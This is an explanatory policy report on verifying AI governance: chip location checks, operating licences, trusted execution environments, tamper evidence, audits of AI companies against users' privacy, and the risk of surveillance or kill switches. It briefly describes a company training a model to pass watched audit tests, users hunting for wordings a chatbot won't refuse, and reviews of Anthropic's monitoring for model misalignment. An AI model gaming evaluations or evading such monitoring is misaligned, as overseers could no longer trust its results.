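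| FlexHEG | Whether all work on the chip kept to a rule | The details of the work | Designs and a power-measuring prototype |

Ansari surveys 20 hardware mechanisms, including these, and rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Billing records, physical inspections and export controls are deployable now. On-chip metering, proofs of training, flexHEG and hardware off-switches need research and development. A system in which several governments must jointly sign before a training run can start is speculative, and nobody has built a prototype.

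A national regulator can make good use of the mature mechanisms because it can compel companies to cooperate and punish them if they lie. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that stays reliable even when a government is cheating, and most of the mechanisms Ansari considers best for that purpose don't exist yet. Inspections are the main exception, but they are labour-intensive and can't provide a continuous record.

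Several of these missing mechanisms would take as long as operating licences, with 18 months to four years of development followed by four years of deployment. Ansari compares this timetable with how long a few countries and companies will still dominate advanced chipmaking and so be able to insist on new hardware. Ansari estimates that this dominance will end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. If work began in January 2027, even the fastest schedule would end in mid-2032 and could miss the earlier date.

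Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range for flexHEG using a different method. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker. One favoured option is replacing the card that connects a server to the network, though a determined owner might find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than a built-in one.

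Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work by governments or chip companies may be more advanced. The ratings also date from April 2026, before *Sable* and *FlashProve-Next* appeared. Those systems make proofs about a model's answers look much more practical, but not proofs about its training.

### Trust in the manufacturer

Every attestation ultimately depends on a manufacturer's keys. Anyone who holds those keys, or can get a false key certified, could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, without owning the chip. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that Nvidia had never done this for the American government, and an American inspector would have the same concern about Huawei. Gloria Z considers trust in manufacturers' keys the biggest open question for TEEs.

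Outsiders can't confirm that a chip matches its published design just by examining it. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might come close would destroy it. Inspectors could take some chips apart and compare them with the design, but they still couldn't be certain about the chips in use.

Researchers have also defeated the protections in several widely used commercial TEEs. Manufacturers can often fix these flaws, and a careful regulator would reject attestations from machines without the fixes. But most commercial products, including Nvidia's, aren't designed to withstand attacks by a government that has the hardware in its own building.

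Simpler hardware would help. OpenTitan and Caliptra are security chip designs that anyone can study, and commercial products already contain some open designs. A guarantee processor or a network gateway doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival countries could make one together in an older factory under joint supervision. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result when at least two of them agree. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features on AI chips partly for this reason, and their argument is persuasive where the two sides don't trust each other's chipmakers.

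### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari accepts that no chip will withstand every attack but argues that none needs to. The approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use seals, cameras and records so that any secret diversion of nuclear material is likely to be detected. The equivalent for AI chips is an enclosure that shows signs of damage if someone opens it.

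The argument depends on scale, because a company or government that wants to train a large model in secret has to tamper with many chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible to modify thousands of them one at a time. If the chatbot company had opened 100 of its 10,000 enclosures, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been opened, provided they could recognise the damage.

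Petrie and Aarne agree that evidence of tampering is sufficient for checking what chips have already done. Such evidence is much less useful against a government that breaks an agreement openly, because that government no longer cares what inspectors find. It could put thousands of experts to work on the enclosures and, if they found a flaw, exploit it on all its chips. To guard against this, the enclosure would have to destroy its keys or permanently disable the chip when someone broke in. Such an enclosure is harder to build, and a false alarm could ruin a very expensive chip.

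Having many chips does not protect against theft, because a single compromised machine could be enough to steal M's weights. Finding the broken seal afterwards would not get them back. Inspectors would also find no damage if someone had built the weakness in at the factory, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from governments. Petrie and Aarne also note that people can apparently defeat some of the seals used in the Cold War.

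For national regulation, evidence of tampering is probably enough in most cases. A company that opened its enclosures would risk fines and would need its staff to keep quiet. That risk would not deter everyone. Dozens of Volkswagen employees, for example, helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

How useful the evidence is to rival states depends on how soon they get it. In a simple game-theory model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement holds if the other states detect a cheat early enough to keep that state's chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent or less. The model also assumes that governments see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development and don't value victory far above the existing balance of power. An annual inspection might be too slow to catch a cheat in time, since a hidden cluster could finish a large training run between visits.

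## Do audits of AI companies keep users' conversations private?

An inspector has to examine the company as well as its hardware to find out whether it tested its model properly or kept quiet about an incident. A provider audit is an outside examination of a provider's records, systems and procedures against a stated rule. If the young chatbot company were audited, the auditors could do most of their work without anyone opening a user's conversation. Audits come closest to private messages when they examine what users do, because the auditor then needs either the conversations or the results of the company's own scanning.

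### What an auditor can examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed regular outside audits for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would have access to a wide range of material, only some of which contains users' messages.

| Material | What the auditor can learn | Does it expose conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs | Whether the company followed its own safety rules | Rarely |
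| Test results | Whether the tests took place and what they found | Only if the company built the tests from real chats |
| The model itself | How it responds to the auditor's own prompts | No, unless it repeats private text from its training data |
| Records of computing use | Whether the company trained a model it didn't declare | No |
| Staff interviews | What the documents leave out | Only if someone describes a chat |
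| Security systems | Whether thieves could steal the model or users' data | Possibly, if the auditor can enter the systems that store chats |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how the company responded | Often, since the incident may be a conversation |
| Samples of user traffic | How the model and its filters work in ordinary use | Yes |

Auditors can learn a lot from the model alone. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, auditors be allowed to send it large numbers of prompts. A deeper audit might include access to the weights, permission to fine-tune the model, and a version without safeguards, so that auditors can see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. Auditors should be able to simulate realistic traffic, and the company should not be able to watch their tests, because it could then train its model to pass them.

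An auditor can test how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests without reading users' messages, by writing the requests used in the test. If the chatbot refuses 970 of 1,000 requests that it ought to refuse, its refusal rate for requests of that type is probably between 96 and 98 per cent. But the result depends on how well the auditor's requests imitate those of real users, some of whom will spend weeks looking for a wording that the chatbot doesn't refuse.

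Incident reports are harder to keep private. The company can remove the user's name, but a conversation about a rare illness and a dispute with an employer may identify the person anyway. If the user was the victim, the company can ask for permission to share the conversation, but a user suspected of misuse is unlikely to agree.

### Why a sample of real chats misses rare misuse

An auditor could instead ask for a random sample of real conversations. This works well for common failures, since a sample of 300 will probably expose a filter that fails 1 per cent of the time. But if the filter fails in one conversation in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 conversations for the same chance of finding a failure, and nearly all of them will be innocent.

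Auditing for misuse can require examining millions of conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors during eleven months when its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor can establish the number of exchanges and the dates from usage records and settings, but a person or program has to examine what the contractors wrote to find out whether any of them took advantage of the gap. At 30 seconds an exchange, reading them all would take more than 500 people a full working year.

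The company would probably search the conversations with software and show the auditor whatever was flagged. The auditor would then read far fewer conversations, but the software would still scan all of them, and the auditor would have to judge how much the software missed.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Three articles set out most of its powers, starting with the power to request documents.

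Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. It has to give the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

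None of these powers is aimed at users' conversations. The required documents describe how the provider built and tested its model, and the AI Office's experts can test it with their own prompts. But "any further information" is broad, and the three articles do not exclude chat logs from it. If the chatbot company reported that its product had encouraged a user to commit suicide, the Commission might reasonably doubt a one-paragraph summary and ask for the conversation itself.

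Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to ask only for data that is strictly necessary and to keep what they receive confidential. A request for one conversation about a reported death would probably meet that requirement, but one for a month of all users' chats would be very hard to justify when the AI Office can test the model directly.

### What outside evaluators have seen at Anthropic

Most published audits of AI companies so far are voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several, relying mainly on internal company material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report with and without redactions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a report of February 2026, Anthropic also supplied an internal review and some results of its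 monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed AI agents that the companies use internally, so it mainly examined activity inside the companies rather than what customers type.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) shows what an auditor can gain from unpublished material. Anthropic had argued in its August report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims it did not intend. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far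 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR considered Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed with the overall verdict, but the examples changed its reasons for agreeing.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal report. They did not search customers' chats as a result, but they could not check the report against the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

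METR now has much more access to Anthropic. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without Anthropic's approval.

Press accounts differ on what this means for customers' data. CNA lists it among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's publications, while Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says METR has no access to it. Redaction keeps a conversation out of the published report, but an evaluator may already have read it. Denying access prevents that, though evaluators then have to trust Anthropic about anything that only the conversations could show.

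So far, the most extensive redactions have protected commercial secrets. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company had provided test scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress, and interviews with its researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

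### Deeper audits come closer to users' messages

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence the results deserve. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best audits of early 2026 reached only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

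Reaching the highest level would require ways to detect what a company has left out. The proposal suggests randomly sampling logs, comparing public and private documents, and giving whistleblowers protected channels and rewards. It also calls for continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as patterns in users' behaviour. Logs may contain conversations, and software may have to read conversations to find these patterns, so audits that rely less on trusting the company may expose more about its users.

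Auditors can reduce the exposure of users' conversations by working on the company's premises or on devices that the company monitors. They can also divide the work so that no one person sees everything, and have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Companies already use similar arrangements in mergers, where a separate "clean team" examines confidential files and stays out of business decisions. But a confidentiality agreement only stops auditors from repeating what they have read, so it is better for users if auditors never receive the text.

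Software can sometimes keep users' conversations private during an audit. PySyft, a system from the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined, lets two parties run an evaluation inside protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested it, but only on small systems that were not serving customers.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Protecting users' privacy can be a good reason, but a company could also use it as an excuse, so the auditor should ask whether test prompts or a redacted extract would provide the same information.

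An auditor who needs the company's business may not challenge it. Companies currently choose their own auditors and negotiate the terms of each audit, often in secret. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company, and an independent body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want payment systems that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they examine.

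### Companies already scan the conversations

An auditor who reads no chats may still rely on a company that has scanned all of them. Critics can fairly object that such an audit still depends on content inspection, which the company does instead of the auditor.

The large providers were scanning conversations for misuse well before these audits began. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that when users seemed to be planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers could ban the account, and if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might tell the police. It was not reporting self-harm cases to the police at that time, to respect users' privacy.

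Anthropic also ran automated classifiers. Under its 2025 consumer policy, it normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but if a classifier had flagged a chat as a violation, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If users allowed Anthropic to train on their chats, it could store them for up to five years.

Google's 2025 privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Human reviewers read some of the chats, partly to improve the product. Google disconnected those chats from users' accounts but could keep them for up to three years, even if users deleted the originals. Its general privacy terms also allowed it to give information to the authorities to prevent a death or serious injury.

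Companies would still scan users' conversations without audits, because they want to stop fraud, protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. But regulation could encourage more scanning, because a company that has to show it is reducing misuse can do so more easily with a large archive of flagged conversations. A regulator can weaken that incentive by accepting test results as evidence and by asking the company to justify how long it keeps chats.

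### A court can stop a company from deleting chats

People other than the company and its auditors can also obtain stored conversations. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what the chatbot had produced.

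The order covered conversations that users had deleted, including those of people with no connection to the lawsuit. It did not affect customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan or those whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

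OpenAI had promised to delete those chats, normally within 30 days, but the order overrode that promise. No AI regulator was involved, and most of the users were not suspected of anything. An audit rule that makes companies keep more conversations would therefore also make more of them available in later lawsuits.

### Studying conversations in bulk

Some questions about users concern patterns, and a company can answer them without showing anybody a transcript. Anthropic published a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in four main steps:

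1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out private details.
2. The software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that contain too few users.
4. Another model checks the summaries for private information before an analyst sees them.

An analyst using Clio might learn that many users want help with job applications, but not what any one of them wrote. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

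Anthropic has used the method since early 2025 for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with its models. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published a comparable study of about a million ChatGPT conversations. AI models classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. An auditor could use such a system to see whether people were using a model for purposes its developer had not tested.

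Clio limits how much of users' conversations people see, but a machine still reads everything. The minimum group size also removes rare cases, which may matter most to an auditor looking for misuse. Users stay anonymous only while nobody traces a group back to its members. For example, Anthropic reported that Clio had uncovered a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The conversations looked like a violation only when taken together. Anthropic removed the accounts, which required connecting the pattern to particular customers.

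### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Business customers can sometimes buy a zero-retention contract, under which the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. This protects them well against later demands, because a court or an auditor cannot obtain a record that does not exist. The protection held under the 2025 order for customers who had it.

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider can still run a filter on conversations while it processes them. OpenAI's terms also made an exception for images that appeared to show child sexual abuse, which it could keep for human review. Zero retention makes some audits harder, because if the chatbot company stores nothing, nobody can go back and check whether its filter missed an attack last month. A provider may also withdraw the option for its most capable models, as Anthropic did with its 30-day retention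 rule for Fable 5.

Ordinary users mostly don't have such contracts. They depend on the provider's standard policy, which it can change.

### What happens when a sealed filter flags a conversation?

Gloria Z proposes a way to keep the filter while preventing the company from reading the chats. The model and the filter would both run inside a TEE, sealed off from the machine's operator. The user's app would encrypt each prompt so that only the sealed system could open it. An auditor would study the filter's code and confirm that every machine was running it, but would not receive any traffic. Conversations that the filter flagged would go to a second sealed system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules.

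Identity checks could work similarly. An outside company could confirm a user's age and issue a zero-knowledge proof of it, so neither the model provider nor the auditor would need to link a name to a chat.

Suppose the chatbot company adopts this design. Its users hold a million conversations a day, and in ten of them someone is seeking help with serious violence. The filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about 1,000 conversations. The second system then checks every flagged conversation. If it confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones, the company has about 28 conversations to review instead of more than 1,000. About eight of the 28 are correctly flagged and 20 are mistakes. The second system adds little if it makes the same errors as the filter, such as wrongly flagging a crime novelist's questions.

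The company still has to decide what happens to the 28.

| What the system does | What leaves the sealed area | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Nothing | The user tries again with different wording |
| Adds the case to a daily count | A number | Nobody outside can tell how many flags were mistakes |
| Suspends the account | The account's identity and the fact that the system suspected it | An innocent user can't appeal unless someone sees the conversation |
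| Sends the chat to a human reviewer | The text | The reviewer reads about 20 innocent conversations a day |
| Reports the user to the police without review | The text and the user's identity | The police investigate about 20 innocent people a day |

If the system only refuses requests and keeps counts, the company can keep its privacy promise. Suspending a user reveals something about them, though they could choose to release the conversation to appeal. If the company reports a user to the police, the sealed system has to release the message and the identity of its writer, because officers need both. A company that promises to report planned attacks therefore can't also promise that nobody will ever read a chat.

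The auditor's main job is to examine how conversations can leave the system. The code should specify which categories of conversation can leave, how certain the system must be that a conversation fits one of them, and who holds the decryption key. The company could publish how many conversations leave each month, and an auditor could compare that number with a tamper-evident log. Gloria Z also warns that someone who controls the routing of requests could send one person's prompts to a compromised machine. Her remedies include hiding users' identities from the routing system and publishing every software release so that the company can't secretly make a special version for one target.

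Sealing the filter makes it harder to improve, because engineers can't study its mistakes as they normally would. They would need invented examples or conversations that users volunteer. A filter that examines one conversation at a time would also miss a spam network like the one Clio found. To catch one, the sealed system would have to store and compare many users' chats, and the auditor would have to check how long it kept them.

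The seal also doesn't protect data once it leaves the sealed system. If the chatbot calls an outside search service, that service receives whatever the chatbot sends. Researchers still have to test the methods for auditing sealed systems on the largest models and in everyday use.

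## How could narrow technical checks grow into surveillance or remote control?

A landmark server that times a chip's reply collects very little information, and so does an auditor who reads only a filter's code. But the law behind a check may permit more than the check needs, and officials may want more once the equipment and records exist. Scope expansion means using a power or data store for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It can start when officials ask a broader question or find a new use for old records, or when a tool for checking chips also becomes able to stop them. Even if officials behave perfectly, outsiders may steal centrally stored records and keys.

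### When the question widens

American chip controls at first depended on where a chip was, and now they also depend on who is using it. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains that under the 2022 export controls, Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses that gap. It has the same purpose as the earlier controls, but while a location check could help enforce those, enforcing the new rule requires the names and owners of a data centre's customers. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals, so Commerce acted before Congress had explicitly granted it that power.

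A proposed US rule for cloud companies gained new purposes between 2021 and 2024. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace it to an executive order of January 2021. Hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks in the SolarWinds attack, partly through Microsoft's cloud services, and the order directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The plan stalled when industry objected. By the time Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024, it was also meant to stop Chinese companies from evading the chip controls and to show the government who was training powerful AI models.

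Under the draft, a provider would have had to report any foreign customer that it knew was going to train a large AI model with the potential for malicious cyber use. The report would have covered:

- the computing power the customer expected to use
- the start and finish dates
- information about the model itself
- the customer's security practices, including past breaches

Commerce could then have used "special measures" to make the provider close the account, or to stop it from opening one.

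Usage records can show that a customer booked 10,000 chips for 30 days, and a classifier may suggest that the job is training. But neither the records nor the chips' power draw can show whether the finished model will have the potential for malicious use, such as breaking into computers. Even the developer may not know before training ends. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on customers for information such as how they tested their models. A provider that doubted a customer's answers would have to examine the customer's training data or model, so a rule that started with identity checks could have led to content inspection.

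Supporters could reply that very few foreign companies had the money and skill to train such models. Most leading developers in friendly countries had also agreed to share similar information voluntarily. That was a reasonable defence in 2024, but a fixed threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper. Allison and Triolo suggest a less intrusive arrangement, in which each developer reports to its own government and the American cloud company confirms only that the developer has filed its report.

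### The dispute over "workload verification"

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade body, raised a similar objection to the Chip Security Act. Writing in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* the week before a House committee considered the bill in March 2026, ITI's Mike Flynn accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but objected to the phrase "workload verification methods". Flynn argued that even a hint that companies might have to tell the US government what tasks customers were running would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers, who would advertise their products as tracking-free.

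ITI's members sell the products in question, so it has an interest in opposing the bill, but the phrase does come from the bill itself. The May 2025 text on congress.wiki lists workload verification among the methods that Commerce would have to assess, though it doesn't require anyone to use it. The same part of the bill is more worrying because it would have allowed almost any use. It required Commerce to look for mechanisms that could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" Commerce considered appropriate, and to write requirements for any it found.

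Later versions of the bill are narrower. The Congressional Budget Office's summary of the committee's March 2026 text lists site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, and does not mention workloads. In June, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill. That text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), omits both "workload verification" and the open-ended purpose.

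The June text would still require Commerce to examine "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation of chips, and would let it later require the methods it chose. A future Secretary of Commerce could therefore argue for workload checks without asking Congress for a new law. Commerce would have to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, which would make such checks harder to justify but would not forbid them. Flynn's objection is much weaker against the June text than against the original. The final wording may differ again, though Eastland reported only small changes.

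### What joined records can reveal

The June text of the bill would let Commerce keep a register of exported chips and their users, and demand information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. CBO notes that companies that don't need an export licence would also have to supply information.

You can learn little about people from a list of chips unless you combine it with other lists. Suppose the young chatbot company rents its 10,000 chips in Malaysia.

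| Record | Who holds it | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | The US Commerce Department | 10,000 chips are in a building near Kuala Lumpur, with a little-known company as their end-user |
| Customer file | The compute provider | The company's owners, directors and key staff, with their home addresses |
| Job record | The compute provider | All 10,000 chips began one job on 1 March, and the booking ends on 30 March |

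Because the company's name links all three records, anyone who has them knows who is training a large model, where those people live and roughly when they will finish. A competitor could bring forward its own release, and a foreign intelligence service would know which engineers to approach. Removing the names would not help much. If only one customer in Malaysia started a 10,000-chip job on 1 March, the job's date and size would identify that customer.

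Some people already want to reuse such a register. Rehman, the blogger who criticised the Act's loose inspection rules, wants it to be compulsory, partly in the belief that it could later help to verify an AI treaty. Many supporters of a treaty would welcome that, but Congress would have approved the register to catch smugglers. From the opposite side, Kellerman warns in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the US government could easily subpoena location data from exporters even if it kept no database of its own.

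A company that hands records to a regulator can't assume that the matter will stay with that regulator. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, in 2024 over possible export violations. According to a government statement reported by NPR, the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. After officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in 2025, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The case is ordinary law enforcement and a poor example of abuse, since both departments were investigating suspected chip smuggling.

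### A surveillance law that reached more companies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a better-documented example of scope expansion. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), it authorised surveillance of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. It also let the government compel help from American companies classed as "electronic communication service providers". Intelligence agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public (2026). When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too.

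In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider beyond telephone companies, email services and other communication businesses with access to people's messages. The definition now also covers other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. On a plain reading, that could include a data-centre operator that rents out machines and never looks at what customers send. Critics warned that the change could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wants Congress to revise the definition.

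An AI rule enforced through chip checks might require a compute provider to report only chip-hours and customers' names, but a surveillance law could still require the same company to help agencies access the messages on its machines. The AI rule's privacy safeguards might not prevent that.

The uses of Section 702 have also widened, which shows that a power can spread a long way without anyone breaking the law. According to EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), a temporary measure against terrorism came to be used for work on drug trafficking and cybersecurity. The surveillance court approved at least some of this expansion. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists the categories the court had authorised as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons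 proliferation and international drug trafficking.

It is harder to tell how far the searches have spread. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports that the FBI ran 7,413 searches of Americans' data in the year to November 2025, up 34 per cent from 5,518 the year before. But a defender of the programme told CyberScoop that searches had dropped dramatically, so much that official watchdogs wondered whether the FBI had become too cautious. Both claims may well be true, over different periods. People also disagree about whether some uses of a filtering tool should count as searches.

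Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continued because orders already in force last until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers and congressional aides say the surveillance court approved another year in March 2026, which would take the programme to about March 2027. Until then, companies must still comply or the court can hold them in contempt. After that, unless Congress renews the programme, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. One bill before Congress in June would have extended the law unchanged, while another would have narrowed the definition of a provider and required a warrant to search for Americans' data.

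Defenders of chip checks can fairly say that the comparison has limits, because Section 702 was a power to collect private communications from the start, whereas a location check collects none. But Section 702 had an expiry date that forced Congress to debate it every few years, and the June text of the Chip Security Act has none.

### From checking a chip to switching it off

Unlike a location check, an operating licence can stop a chip, because the chip needs regular signatures from whoever holds the private key to keep running. The key holder can disable a computer abroad by withholding those signatures, without breaking into it or persuading a local court.

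Suppose a million exported chips each have a licence that lasts 29 days, with renewal dates spread evenly over that time. If the issuer stopped signing renewals today, about 34,500 chips would shut down every day, and all would be off within a month. This would shut down hospitals' chips as well as smugglers' unless the issuer renewed some licences and refused others.

Chips with such licences don't exist yet, but some proposals already combine location checks with a way to disable the chip. Kellerman quotes a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes that a chip deactivate itself, or limit what it can do, if it is moved to an unauthorised area. According to AI Frontiers, securing such a feature may require more extensive technical changes than a location check does.

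The June text of the Chip Security Act does not ban kill switches, which let somebody disable a device remotely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a stronger draft that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Under the June text, the section is only not to be interpreted as *directing* Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which means restricting a chip by location. The text also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers untouched. Its requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so if Commerce did find authority to require a switch, it would be for computers abroad.

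In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and should not have them. China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company, and TRT World reported in December that the regulator was asking whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied this. The regulator's questions are not evidence that a backdoor exists, but foreign buyers can't reliably confirm Nvidia's denial because outsiders can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip.

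Reber and other critics of chip controls have cited the Clipper chip, which the US government began promoting in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen to a call. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. The plan failed within a few years.

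Clipper's stored keys could decrypt people's conversations, whereas the key in a location check only signs a random number to show which chip replied. The key for an operating licence can't decrypt anyone's data either, though it can be used to shut down their computer. Clipper is a better warning about trust, because a foreign customer may refuse to buy a chip that another government partly controls, whatever the control is for.

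Supporters of location checks point out that people accept similar features in iPhones, which their owners can find and disable after a theft. Reber answered that the user chooses and controls those features. An export rule would give that control to someone else.

A more persuasive reply to fears of a kill switch is that Washington can already cut off many foreign users without one. In June 2026, an order to Anthropic was enough to end access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kellerman makes a similar point about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no kill switch, but it depends on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence. By contrast, chips that a foreign company owns and runs itself can keep working for some time after a political quarrel, but an operating licence would take that independence away.

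### Central records and keys as targets

The danger that someone will steal an AI chip's licence-signing key or a national register of exported chips is still a forecast, because neither exists yet. But hackers have stolen similar keys and records from organisations with strong reasons to protect them. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read US officials' emails, including those of the Commerce Secretary. A US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key. In 2022, hackers stole software-signing certificates from Nvidia, and criminals then used them to make malicious programs look genuine. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

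What a thief could do with an AI chip system depends on what the thief took.

| What the attacker obtains | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| One chip's identity key | Fake that chip's location. If the same key also vouches for a trusted execution environment, trick users into sending private prompts to an unsafe machine |
| The licence-signing key | Keep smuggled chips running, but not switch off anyone else's |
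| Control of the licence server | Refuse renewals and shut down lawful users |
| The key that signs the chip's built-in control software | Install altered software, which might disable the chip or expose its data |
| The chip register joined to customer files | Find valuable hardware and the people who run it |

A stolen licence-signing key would be especially hard to replace, because in Petrie's design the matching public key is a permanent part of the chip. Unless the chip also carried spare keys, the issuer could not cancel the stolen one, and the thief could license every chip of that design for as long as the chip worked. Requiring several governments to sign each licence would make theft harder but give an attacker more places to interrupt renewals.

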